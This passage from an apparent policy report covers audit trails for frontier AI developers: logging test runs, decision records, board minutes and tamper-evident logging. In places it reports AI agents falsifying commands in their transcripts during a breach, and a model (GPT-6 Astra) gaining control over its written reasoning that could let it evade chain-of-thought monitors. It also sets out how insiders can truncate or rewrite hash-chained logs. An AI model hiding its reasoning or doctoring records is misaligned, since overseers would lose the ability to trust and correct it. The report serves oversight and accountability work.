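The right figure isn't necessarily 52%, because the highest of several scores is partly luck, and the more often a company runs a test, the luckier its best score is likely to be. Suppose a model has a 47% chance of getting any question right on any attempt. One run of 100 questions would still reach 50% about 31% of the time, and the best of five such runs would reach it about 84% of the time. One could also reasonably object to counting the best of ten attempts, since a malicious user may not be able to tell which one is correct. A reviewer who has the full log, rather than only the average, can weigh these points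 and knows to ask whether the company repeated run 5.

This is why the company has to log the rule before it sees the results. The rule might be that any configuration reaching 50% raises the alarm unless three repeats all score below 50%. If the company decided to use the average only after seeing the 52%, the order of the entries would show it. If it chose the average beforehand, the log would show that staff followed a bad rule, which a reviewer could criticise.

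Suppose a sixth run, with a longer time limit, stopped after 40 questions with 24 correct. Its 60% isn't a valid score, because the first 40 questions may have been easier than the rest, but the reviewer would still want to know whether the run crashed or someone stopped it. McCaslin and colleagues say a report should give the mean, the maximum and the number of runs, among other figures. A public report that followed their standard would probably reveal run 5, but it could still leave out the unfinished run.

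### How much detail to keep

Ojewale and colleagues warn that long-running systems can generate millions of records. Training software can report scores at every step, and few reviewers will read them. A workable approach is to record in the audit trail anything that changes the model or someone's conclusions about it, and to keep the step-by-step scores in the engineering logs, with a hash of those logs in the trail.

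As an exception, the company should keep complete transcripts of tests for dangerous capabilities. In Anthropic's three incidents, a summary written at the time would have missed the passages in which Claude recognised that a system was real, because nobody then knew what to look for. The internal audit proposal also lists the raw logs of adversarial tests, including the attacks tried and the model's responses.

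Transcripts are large and sensitive, so they should be kept in a separate, restricted store, with references to them in the audit trail. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes such an arrangement for AI agents that write software. A signed statement identifies the task, the model and the responsible person, and cites each session log by its location and hash. The agent's tools cannot access the log store or the signing key. This would help against agents like those in the Hugging Face breach, some of which falsified commands in their transcripts. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company with a commercial interest in the subject, and they describe the components but do not report on their use in practice. They acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that a statement is true or complete.

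The same arrangement helps with personal data. If a company has to delete a transcript because it contains a user's details, the signed statement remains, but a reviewer can no longer check the company's claims against the transcript. Where possible, it is better to remove personal details before storing the transcript. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging facts about an exchange rather than its text, and their library stores hashes of requests and responses with an optional short preview. Staff have privacy interests too, but a trail without names cannot show who knew or who decided. One compromise is to use staff numbers in the main log and keep the list of names in the restricted store for as long as the log exists.

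METR's template has the developer keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. METR drew the template mainly from a European code of practice and says it does not represent METR's own recommendations. The rule should also cover the underlying evidence, because a company could otherwise keep a description for ten years and delete the transcripts behind it after one. The ten-year period also never begins for a model that never goes on the market, like OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even if staff use it internally for months. Counting from the last use of the model, or of any model fine-tuned from it, would avoid this.

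Keeping the weights of every checkpoint for that long would be expensive. A developer could instead keep hashes of all checkpoints, and weights only for those it deployed or tested for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer who doubts an old score could then rerun the test.

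## What to record about release approvals, accepted risks and board deliberations

Once the log identifies a model and its test results, a decision record can refer to both and add who weighed the results and why they went ahead, which software can't capture. A developer can use one form for release approvals, risk acceptances and waivers, because much the same questions apply to each.

### The fields of a decision record

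| Field | What to write in it |
|---|---|
| Decision | The exact action permitted: which checkpoint, which users, which uses, from what date |
| Decider and authority | The people who decided, and the rule that gives them the power to do so |
| Options considered | The realistic alternatives and why the deciders rejected them |
| Evidence seen | The versions of the documents the deciders received, and when |
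| Rule applied | The clause and version of the safety framework, and how the facts fit it |
| Dissent | Objections in the objector's own words, and the reply |
| Conditions | What must remain true or still has to happen, who is responsible, and by when |
| Expiry | The date on which the decision lapses unless someone renews it |
| Reopening event | An observation that sends the question back to the deciders before that date |

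A release approval has to be narrow. Approval for a release to 50 vetted organisations shouldn't cover a release to the public, which carries different risks.

Companies tend to describe whoever made a decision with a word such as "leadership". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a more precise scheme. The Code, a voluntary set of commitments that developers sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires them to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. A decision record could state which of these roles each person signed in. For example, the head of a product might own the risk of launching it, while the board oversees that risk and internal auditors provide assurance. If one person signed as both owner and assurer, a reviewer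 could spot the conflict of interest without knowing anything about the model.

The options field matters because almost any release looks reasonable when there is nothing to compare it with. Delay and a narrower release are nearly always available, so the entry should explain why the deciders rejected them. The evidence field should list only what the deciders received, since a test result that existed in the company may never have reached them. It should also record when they received each item, because a reviewer would have less confidence in an approval if a long safeguards report had arrived an hour before the deciders signed.

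An empty dissent field could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody asked. The chair should ask each participant for objections and, if there are none, write that down.

Without an expiry date, a temporary exception easily becomes permanent. The reopening event covers bad news that arrives before that date. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters and relied on isolating the models from the internet. If a named person had accepted that risk, and the record had listed any sign of internet access as a reopening event, the alert of 26–27 June would have sent the decision back to that person. Instead, on-call staff advised that the run need not stop.

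Accepted risks can also add up, even if each one looks small when someone approves it. Each new approval should therefore list the waivers and risk acceptances still open for the same model.

### Approvals, waivers and signed statements in the 2026 design

The design by Ojewale and colleagues has three kinds of entry for human decisions. An `Approval` authorises an action, such as using a dataset, deploying a model version or widening a rollout. A `RiskWaiver` permits a departure from a standard control, with an explicit limit in time or scope. An `Attestation` is a signed statement, for example that the evaluations are complete or that the company has followed a policy.

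Suppose a developer requires six evaluations before release, and staff haven't finished the sixth, a test of long cyberattacks. The head of evaluations signs an `Attestation` that the other five are complete for a particular checkpoint. The head of security enters a `RiskWaiver` for the sixth. The waiver covers 20 named customers and expires on 30 June. The person in charge of releases then enters an `Approval` that covers the same customers and refers to both earlier entries. If staff open the model to everyone on 15 June, a reviewer who lists the model's entries in time order will see that the rollout went beyond the waiver.

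Each entry records the decision's owner, the reasons or statement, the identifiers of the models or data it applies to, any constraints, and references to supporting documents such as risk assessments. This covers about half of the nine fields. The design doesn't require rejected options, dissent or a reopening event, and a reference to a report doesn't show that the owner read it.

A company could add the missing fields, such as one for dissent, without reprogramming the software that Ojewale and colleagues wrote. Staff type their entries in response to prompts, which the software takes from a short configuration file listing the required fields. A company could remove a field just as easily, so the log should also record changes to that file.

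A signed statement should describe what the signatory checked personally and whom they relied on for the rest. Otherwise, "the evaluations are complete" could mean that the signatory checked every run or that a colleague told them so.

### GPT-6 Astra and the fall in monitorability

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much of a decision record an outsider can fill in from public documents. The company's models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI uses other models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports in the system card that this monitoring has become harder with Astra, which tends to write shorter reasoning and sometimes none.

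Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI instructed several models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large increase, from 48% to 93%, and concluded that Astra has abilities that could enable it to evade monitoring, though it did not test whether the model succeeds in doing so. In one of OpenAI's simulated-attack tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning was enough to make the monitor miss some of the attacks.

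Some results are reassuring. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught every attack in that last test. OpenAI also found no sign that the model can hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests it could hide only misbehaviour that takes little thought.

OpenAI went ahead because its alignment evaluations showed that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In the safety overview it published on the day of release, OpenAI calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. The table shows the resulting record. "Blank" means the information is missing from both the overview and the passages of the card where OpenAI explains the approval and its reasons for deploying the model.

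| Field | What the public documents contain |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release from 3 September 2026, starting with a limited set of organisations |
| Decider and authority | "OpenAI leadership", after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group; no names |
| Options considered | Blank |
| Evidence seen | Published test results; blank as to what the deciders read |
| Rule applied | Preparedness Framework, for cyber and biological capabilities; no clause cited on monitorability |
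| Dissent | Blank |
| Conditions | Monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run Astra with tools |
| Expiry | Blank |
| Reopening event | A further fall in monitorability beyond "a limit", with no figure |

The blanks under options and dissent matter because OpenAI's reason for releasing Astra partly depends on the thing that got worse. The company relied on alignment evaluations, but a model that can hide its reasoning may also be able to look better behaved in them than it is. OpenAI's card warns that if models used this ability, "evaluations could overestimate a system's alignment". There may be a good answer, perhaps that the evaluations measure what the model does rather than what it writes. If filled in, these fields would show whether anyone raised the problem before release, what answer they got, and whether the deciders considered keeping Astra with its first small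 group of users for longer.

The evidence field has a different problem, because the card has changed. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The decision-makers may well have known this on 3 September, but a reader can't tell from the current card. A decision record would preserve the version of the card they saw.

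It is also unclear whether the release needed a waiver. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. None of the three categories concerns how well people can monitor a model. If the framework still had this form when OpenAI released Astra, the company broke none of its own rules by accepting less monitorability and needed no waiver.

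But OpenAI did accept a risk. The design by Ojewale and colleagues has a gap here, because a `RiskWaiver` applies only when someone departs from a standard control. A company that accepted a risk its rules don't mention would record it, at best, in the reasons for an `Approval`, where it would be easy to leave out. A version for frontier developers should have a fourth kind of entry for accepted risks, whether or not a rule covers them.

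The reopening event is the most promising of the incomplete fields. OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations. It plans to share more about its approach in the coming months. The limit would be useful only if OpenAI logged a figure and a test for it before having results for the next model. Otherwise the company could set the limit just below that model's score.

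### A regulator's list of judgement calls

Maria Federica Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) that outsiders often can't tell that a company made a choice, because a value judgement reads like a technical finding. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, but developers still largely decide which of their choices are worth disclosing.

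Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the steps in a model's life that require value judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. For each step, a developer would state what it decided and on what principles. The Office would not prescribe the answers, but it could compare them across companies, ask why a company is consistently an outlier, and challenge the choices behind the answers.

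Her three examples offer a way to test the idea. One is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as correct answers in its biological tests of Astra. Martino Lena considers this defensible but points out that it is a choice about which error to prefer, since the company would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss one. The effect of the choice differed between tests:

| Test | Raw score | Refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
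|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |

The choice moved Astra across the threshold only in the last test. The list would reveal little about OpenAI in this case, because the company already publishes both scores. It would reveal more about a developer that published one score without explaining how it treated refusals. It would be even more useful if developers also had to state whether the opposite choice would have changed the conclusion, so that the Office could concentrate on the judgements that mattered.

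Another example is the decision to release Astra despite the fall in monitorability. If the list had a step for how much loss of oversight a developer will accept, OpenAI could write that "the remaining risk is acceptable in view of the model's improved alignment", which is roughly what it has already published. Martino Lena deliberately leaves the standard of justification open, so this answer would probably comply. Comparing companies wouldn't help much if they all adopted the same wording. One remedy is to ask which result would have stopped the release. A company can be vague about that too, but the vagueness is easier to notice and harder to defend after an accident.

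Her remaining example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, a few days before the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed it to hosting outside evaluators. A list organised by the technical stages of a model's life could easily miss a decision like this unless it included access for outside testers as a step. Even then, a company could say it had lacked time, and the Office would need the internal record to check whether that was true.

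The proposal is therefore more promising as a list of the points where a company must record a decision than as a way to learn the company's reasons. If the regulator controls the list, the company can't quietly drop a step from it.

### What board minutes must show

Few decisions reach the board, but directors are responsible for making sure that serious safety problems do. Two court cases in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, show what can happen when the minutes contain no evidence that directors did this.

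Delaware courts rarely hold directors liable for business decisions that turn out badly. But under a 1996 ruling known as *Caremark*, directors can be liable if they act in bad faith by making no effort to set up a system for reporting central risks to the board, or by ignoring its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases, partly because they have to prove that something didn't happen.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. According to the complaint, Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers had received worrying test reports before the deaths, but the minutes contained no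 evidence that anyone had told the board. The company replied that it had complied with food regulations and that managers regularly discussed operations with the directors. The court considered neither enough to show that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety.

The Boeing shareholder litigation followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, the board hadn't discussed the subject regularly before the second crash, and managers weren't required to report on it at set intervals. The parties later settled for $237.5 million.

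Both courts were deciding only whether the claims could go ahead, so neither ruled on whether the directors were liable. At that stage a court assumes that the shareholders' factual allegations are true and draws reasonable inferences in their favour. The shareholders had used their inspection rights to obtain company documents before suing, so the courts could draw inferences from what was missing from those documents. Both companies also worked under detailed safety regulation, so it is uncertain how far the same reasoning would apply to an AI developer whose safety rules are mostly its own.

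Still, the cases suggest what a developer's minutes should contain. They should show that the board discusses safety on a fixed schedule. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* puts the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so a board that discussed safety once a year would have about three releases to cover in one meeting. The minutes should also name the people who reported to the board and the documents they presented. Most importantly, they should show that the board received bad news, including open waivers, accepted risks, missed thresholds and unresolved dissent. In *Marchand*, managers had given the board some favourable information about food safety but not the reports that contradicted it. Finally, the minutes should record what the directors asked for, who had to provide it and whether they did.

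The same paper lists release gates, escalation and the power to override controls among the things internal auditors could review. It rates such reviews as cheaper than model tests and slower to go out of date, because decision rights change less often than models. Internal audit reports directly to the board, so it could also give directors bad news without relying on the managers who want to release the product.

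Minutes can show that directors paid attention to a subject without showing that they understood it. Enron's board approved arrangements that let the company's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, run partnerships that did business with Enron despite the conflict of interest, but it required controls and regular reviews. After the company collapsed in 2001, a special committee of its board concluded that the controls were inadequate and that staff had not applied them properly. An AI developer's board could likewise spend an hour on a presentation about improved alignment without learning that monitoring had become less reliable. The minutes would look exemplary to a reviewer who could not compare the presentation with the test results.

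### Whether a record makes people guarded

The main objection to keeping these records is that people speak less freely when they know someone is writing down what they say. An engineer who isn't sure that a result is dangerous may not mention it if a lawyer could later read the remark aloud in court. Managers may make the decision by phone and then hold a meeting only to create a record. The company would then make worse decisions, and its tidy records would mislead reviewers.

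Central banking provides some evidence for this. In 1993 most members of the committee that sets US interest rates learned that the Federal Reserve had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed then agreed to publish these after five years. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, 2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, 2018) examined the same change by using software to analyse what members talked about. It found evidence that members conformed more but also prepared better, and its measure of influence suggested that the gain from better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

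This evidence applies only partly to AI developers. The Fed published word-for-word transcripts, whereas a decision record is a summary that a few authorised people might read. The studies also can't capture conversations that moved to private calls. There appears to be no comparable study of decision records at an AI developer, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

The Fed's experience suggests that recording reasons and dissent, but not everything people say, is a sensible compromise. Participants could then try out half-formed ideas, change their minds and argue with the chair without leaving a transcript. The entry would contain the options, the final reasons and any objection that someone still held when the meeting ended. However, a reviewer couldn't see how the group arrived at its view or whether a senior manager had pressured someone to withdraw an objection. Participants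 could reduce that risk by submitting their views in writing before the meeting.

Dissenters also need protection. A company can promise not to punish anyone for an objection made in good faith, but people will judge the promise by what happens to the first person who relies on it. If the form asks everyone for the strongest reason against the decision, an objection looks less like disloyalty. Some answers will be perfunctory, but asking still seems worthwhile.

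The threat of lawsuits is a weaker argument against keeping records than it seems. Lawyers can use a written objection against the company, but in both Delaware cases the absence of any record of safety discussions counted against the directors. The dispute over OpenAI's releases in 2022 and 2023 also shows that lawyers will ask about undocumented conversations years later, when witnesses may remember them differently.

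A company can also separate learning reviews, which examine what went wrong, from approvals, which permit something to go ahead. Staff can describe their mistakes in a learning review without attaching names to them, as in Anthropic's blameless postmortems, but the people who decide on an approval have to sign it. The separation needs two rules to prevent abuse. Any meeting that ends with permission to proceed counts as an approval, whatever the company calls it. And if a learning review turns up a fact that undermines a decision still in force, someone must record the fact and its date as a reopening event, without attributing it to anyone.

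## Making later changes to the record detectable

A developer could complete a decision record and then rewrite it after a release goes wrong. In an ordinary database, an administrator can change or delete an entry without leaving a trace. Cryptographic methods let a reviewer detect such changes, though they don't prevent them. Most of these methods are decades old, and the simplest is the hash chain.

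### A hash chain with four entries

In a hash chain, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a 256-bit number. That calculation is impractical to do by hand, so this example uses a simpler rule. Each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the number in the new entry and dividing by 997.

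Suppose a developer's rules raise an alarm when a model scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous skills. Staff log four entries.

| Entry | Content | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm threshold set at 50% | 0 × 31 + 50 = 50 | 50 |
| 2 | Model scores 52% | 50 × 31 + 52 = 1,602 | 605 |
| 3 | Staff member 17 approves release | 605 × 31 + 17 = 18,772 | 826 |
| 4 | Model goes to 20 customers | 826 × 31 + 20 = 25,626 | 701 |

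Later, someone changes the 52 to 48 to make the approval look proper. A reviewer who repeats the calculation for entry 2 now gets 601, but the log still contains 605, so verification fails. If the editor replaces 605 with 601, the reviewer gets 702 for entry 3, where the log has 826. Replacing 826 with 702 moves the failure to entry 4, where the reviewer gets 845 and the log has 701.

Whoever keeps a hash-chained log can rewrite any part of it and then recompute every later hash so that they all match again. This takes a computer seconds, even for a million entries.

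The keeper can also delete the last two entries, 3 and 4. Entries 1 and 2 still verify, because an entry's hash doesn't depend on later entries. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, states that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain". The check in *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype for AI assistants that can see a user's screen, accepts even an empty log.

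Replaying a plain chain cannot show whether someone has cut entries from its end, although Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has "altered or truncated" the trail. Their verification program reports how many entries it checked and where it found the first mismatch. If someone had cut the example after entry 2, the program would report two entries and no mismatch, and the reviewer could not tell that there used to be four. The paper suggests signatures and outside anchoring for stronger versions, but the prototype's log relies on the chain alone.

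In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 AI agent actions at ten positions. A plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, because no later entry depends on it. The chain also failed to detect any tampering when they built a second, internally consistent version of the log.

### Signatures by separate writers

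One remedy is for the people who write entries to sign them. Making a digital signature requires a private key, which only the signer should have, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If staff member 17 signs the hash 826, the signature also covers the score, because the hash depends on the score. An editor who changes the score from 52 to 48 changes the hash to 702, and would need staff member 17's private key to sign it. The more departments sign entries, the more people would have to cooperate in a forgery.

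Signatures work only if the signers control their keys. If the IT department keeps copies, it can sign for anyone. Reviewers also need to get the public keys from a source other than the log, since a forger could put a new key next to a new signature. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, does not accept a key as evidence of authorship if the key appears only in the record itself.

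When a signer leaves and a developer cancels their key, a verifier following Abak's rules stops accepting that key as proof of authorship, even for old entries, because a thief could use it to sign a backdated entry. The developer might keep its records for ten years, and many signers will leave in that time. The developer therefore needs independent evidence that each signature is older than the cancellation, such as a timestamp from an outside service.

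The log's format also matters, because a verifier has to hash exactly the same bytes as the writer. When an outside programmer wrote software from the first version of Abak's specification, the text proved ambiguous about what to sign, and the official checkers rejected signatures based on the alternative readings. An auditor could mistake an error like this for tampering.

Signatures don't reveal that entries have been cut from the end of a log, because the signatures on those entries are removed with them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) deals with this by giving each writer a signed receipt that includes the entry's sequence number. A person with a receipt for entry 3 can demand to see that entry and can show that a log ending at entry 2 is incomplete. This works only if somebody keeps the receipt and is willing to use it. An outside testing firm is probably better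 placed to do that than an employee.

### Keys that cannot forge the past

Stolen keys are a particular worry for a frontier developer because its own models might steal them. Forward security limits the damage. The logging system protects an entry with its current key, computes the next key by hashing the current one, and erases the old key. Because the hash cannot feasibly be reversed, an intruder who steals Wednesday's key can compute Thursday's but not Tuesday's. According to *EmLog* (2017), a paper on protecting the logs of small devices, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a scheme of this kind, and Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formally defined the property.

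Forward security would have helped after the Hugging Face breach, when METR could not rule out that agents had tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it. With evolving keys, investigators could have checked the messages stored before the agents took control of the system, but they still couldn't have trusted anything written afterwards.

The method offers less protection against the company itself. Anyone who kept a copy of the first key can compute all the later ones and forge the entire log. Giving the first key to an auditor doesn't solve this, because the company's server needs it too.

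Forward security doesn't stop an intruder from removing the latest entries. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues explain that if a system stores a readable check value next to every entry, an intruder can delete the recent entries and put an older check value back as the current one. Their system, Nitro, keeps a single running check value for the log and encrypts any copies it stores. An intruder may also crash the machine. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) notes that a crash destroys new entries that haven't yet reached storage, so deliberate removal can look like an accident.

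### Anchoring with outside parties

If the company might forge the log, someone outside it has to hold part of the evidence. Anchoring means giving the log's current hash to an outside party. In the example, the company would send its auditor the message "4 entries, hash 701". If the log later contains the forged score, its fourth hash will be 845, and if someone has shortened the log, it will have fewer than four entries. The message reveals almost nothing about the company's work, so trade secrets are not a good reason to refuse.

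Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several ways to anchor a log:

| Method | What a reviewer has to trust | Cost per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Send signed hashes to the other party | The signing key | Negligible |
| Use a timestamping service | The service's operator | Low |
| Use a transparency log, an append-only log that outsiders can check | The log's operator | Low |
| Write hashes to a public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Medium |

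They tested only the blockchain. They argue that a blockchain makes sense when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral intermediary, and that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have. A frontier developer usually knows who its regulator and auditors are, so it has little need for a blockchain.

The company can still rewrite whatever it has logged since the last anchor. If it anchors every midnight, it has until midnight to alter an entry made that morning, so a release approval should trigger its own anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues also warn that an operator could delay anchoring on purpose. A fixed schedule that includes days without new entries would make a late anchor easy to notice.

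Outsiders also have to compare the hashes they receive, because a company could keep two logs and anchor one with the regulator and the other with the auditor, and each would find that its copy verifies. One remedy is to have several independent witnesses sign each new hash before anyone accepts it, which *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) adopts for a system that records AI agents. A company might set up a friendly witness, so Abak requires the verifier to decide that a witness is independent. Having a different key isn't enough, because one person can hold several. Even independent witnesses could collude with the company, and Abak's protocol cannot detect this on its own.

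If the company loses or destroys the log, the outside party holding the anchor can show that the log existed but not what it contained. The company should therefore also keep an encrypted copy elsewhere, ideally on write-once storage, which US securities rules accept for brokers' records.

### Merkle trees and the precedent of website certificates

To check one entry in a hash chain against an anchored hash, a reviewer needs data on every later entry. With about a million entries and 32 bytes for each, that can come to 33.6 megabytes. A Merkle tree greatly reduces the data needed. The logging software hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. The company anchors the root.

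With four entries, the software combines hashes 1 and 2 into one hash and 3 and 4 into another, then combines those two into the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company shows the reviewer entry 2, the hash of entry 1 and the combined hash of entries 3 and 4. The reviewer can compute the root from these and compare it with the anchored one. This is called an inclusion proof, and it grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. The reviewer learns nothing readable about the other entries, so a company could give a court one approval without disclosing the rest of the log.

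A tree also makes it easy to prove that nobody has changed earlier entries. *Key Transparency Protocol* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, defines a consistency proof as one that shows that a new version of a log extends a previous version. Suppose a regulator holds the root of a four-entry log that has since grown to eight entries. The company supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If the regulator combines it with the old root and gets the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

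The main precedent for making changes to a record detectable is Certificate Transparency. Browsers use certificates to check that they are connected to a genuine website, so an attacker with a wrongly issued certificate could impersonate the site. Under this scheme, issuers submit certificates to append-only public logs. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) explains that anyone can monitor the logs, and that anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand an inclusion proof, which shows that the certificate is in the log. If the log's operator can't provide one, that is evidence of misconduct. Reviewers of a frontier developer also need to be able to check its records without trusting its word.

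The comparison with website certificates has limits, because certificates are public and a developer's log would be mostly secret. A website's owner can search the certificate logs for certificates they never requested. Outsiders could confirm that a developer hasn't changed old entries, but few could read an entry and recognise that it was wrong. Staff who sign entries and outside testers could check some entries for errors if they have the right to look up those that concern them.

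### Publishing a hash first and the content later

A developer can also use a hash to show that it made a decision before a certain date without publishing the decision. *Evaluation Cards* lists hashes of non-public preregistrations among the methods evaluators can use when they can't release everything.

OpenAI could use a hash to commit to the limit it intends to set on further loss of monitorability. Before it has results for the next model, it would write down the figure and the test, add a random string so that nobody could find the figure by hashing guesses, and publish the hash. An auditor who later received the document and the string could confirm that the limit existed on the date of publication and hadn't changed since.

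A company could get around this method by preparing ten documents with ten different limits, publishing all ten hashes, and later revealing only the document whose limit its model satisfied. To prevent this, each published hash should be labeled with the decision it belongs to, and the auditor should be able to see every document the company committed to for that decision.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a related method for whole logs. They encrypt each entry with its own key, so that an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive just three keys. Their software computes those keys from a shared key for each batch of entries, so anyone who obtains the shared key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

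### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data. If the log holds only a hash of each transcript, as it does for secret files, the company can delete a transcript without changing the log, and the chain will still verify. The company should also delete the random string hashed with the transcript, or someone could test guesses at the content against the hash.

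If the company encrypted the content, it can destroy the key instead, which also makes any backup copies unreadable. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying one entry's key isn't enough because anyone with the batch key can recompute it. They don't claim that destroying keys satisfies European data protection law, since that depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps the data and whether what remains can still identify someone.

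A company could also delete an embarrassing transcript by claiming that it is personal data. The log should therefore contain an entry for each deletion that gives the legal reason, the person who approved it and the hash of the deleted content. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system produces a signed statement that it has removed a secret, without revealing the secret. In a test, the repaired software removed all 14 types of planted credentials and left nine harmless decoys in place. Credentials tend to have recognisable formats, so medical details in a conversation would probably be harder to find.

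Researchers have also developed hash functions that let the holder of a secret key replace content without changing its hash. A company that used one for its safety record could again rewrite entries unless an outside party held the key.

### What tamper-evident logging costs

Computers usually hold new data in memory before they write it to storage, so a crash can erase an entry after the action it describes has happened. To prevent this, the system has to wait until the entry is in storage before it allows the action. When Beshane tested this on a laptop-class chip, the median delay rose from 0.14 milliseconds to 16 milliseconds, and capacity fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Extra workers didn't help, because the entries have to go into a single sequence.

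The table puts this next to the other main results.

| System | What it logged in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beshane's prototype | Outcomes of one automatic policy check | 16 milliseconds to store an entry safely; 97 milliseconds to seal 100,000 entries in a signed tree |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | Simulated agent actions, plus 38 from real agents | About 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per entry; projected cost of anchoring 100,000 entries $2.30 on a cheap blockchain, $6,885 on Ethereum's main network |
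| Zhao and colleagues' Nitro | Operating-system activity under heavy load | 0 to 2% of entries lost, against 31 to 98% for an earlier tamper-evident system |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric | Records of AI agent runs | At most 61.6 uploads a second in a test with 314 machines, with none lost |

Zhao and colleagues' figures for the earlier system show that a log can be cryptographically sound and still lack most of what happened. A developer that records every command during a large test, such as the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, could realistically overload its logging system.

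Recording decisions this way adds negligible overhead. At 242 entries a second, one machine could store about 20 million entries a day, far more than any company's approvals, waivers and test results. A release tool could easily refuse to run until the approval is in storage and an outside party has confirmed receipt of the hash. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's design for AI agents, the recorder never delays the agent, and drops entries if it can't keep up. That may be reasonable for thousands of small actions, but a release should not go ahead until its approval has been recorded.

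None of these systems was tested on an AI developer's own decisions. Three recorded the behaviour of running AI systems, and Nitro recorded the activity of an operating system. The integrity checks should also work for records of decisions, because the mathematics is the same whatever an entry contains. The tests can't show whether executives would protect their private keys and sign at the time of the decision, or whether their signatures could still be verified after ten years. The people who built the systems also ran the tests, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that no independent party has yet tried to verify one of NovaFabric's exported records.

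### False entries

These methods protect whatever people wrote down, whether or not it was true. If the person who logged the score in the example had originally typed 48 instead of 52, the chain would still verify, the signatures would match, and the auditor would hold the correct hash of a false record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that someone with a signing key can sign a false record and that no later check would detect it.

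Tamper-evidence makes lying somewhat riskier, because the liar has to choose a story before knowing what other evidence will emerge and can't adjust it afterwards. A reviewer who found 52 correct answers in the transcripts would see that the logged score was wrong. But if staff had also falsified the transcripts before logging them, the outside anchors would only make the false score look more trustworthy than it would in an ordinary file.

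## Checking logged training runs against hardware use and model weights

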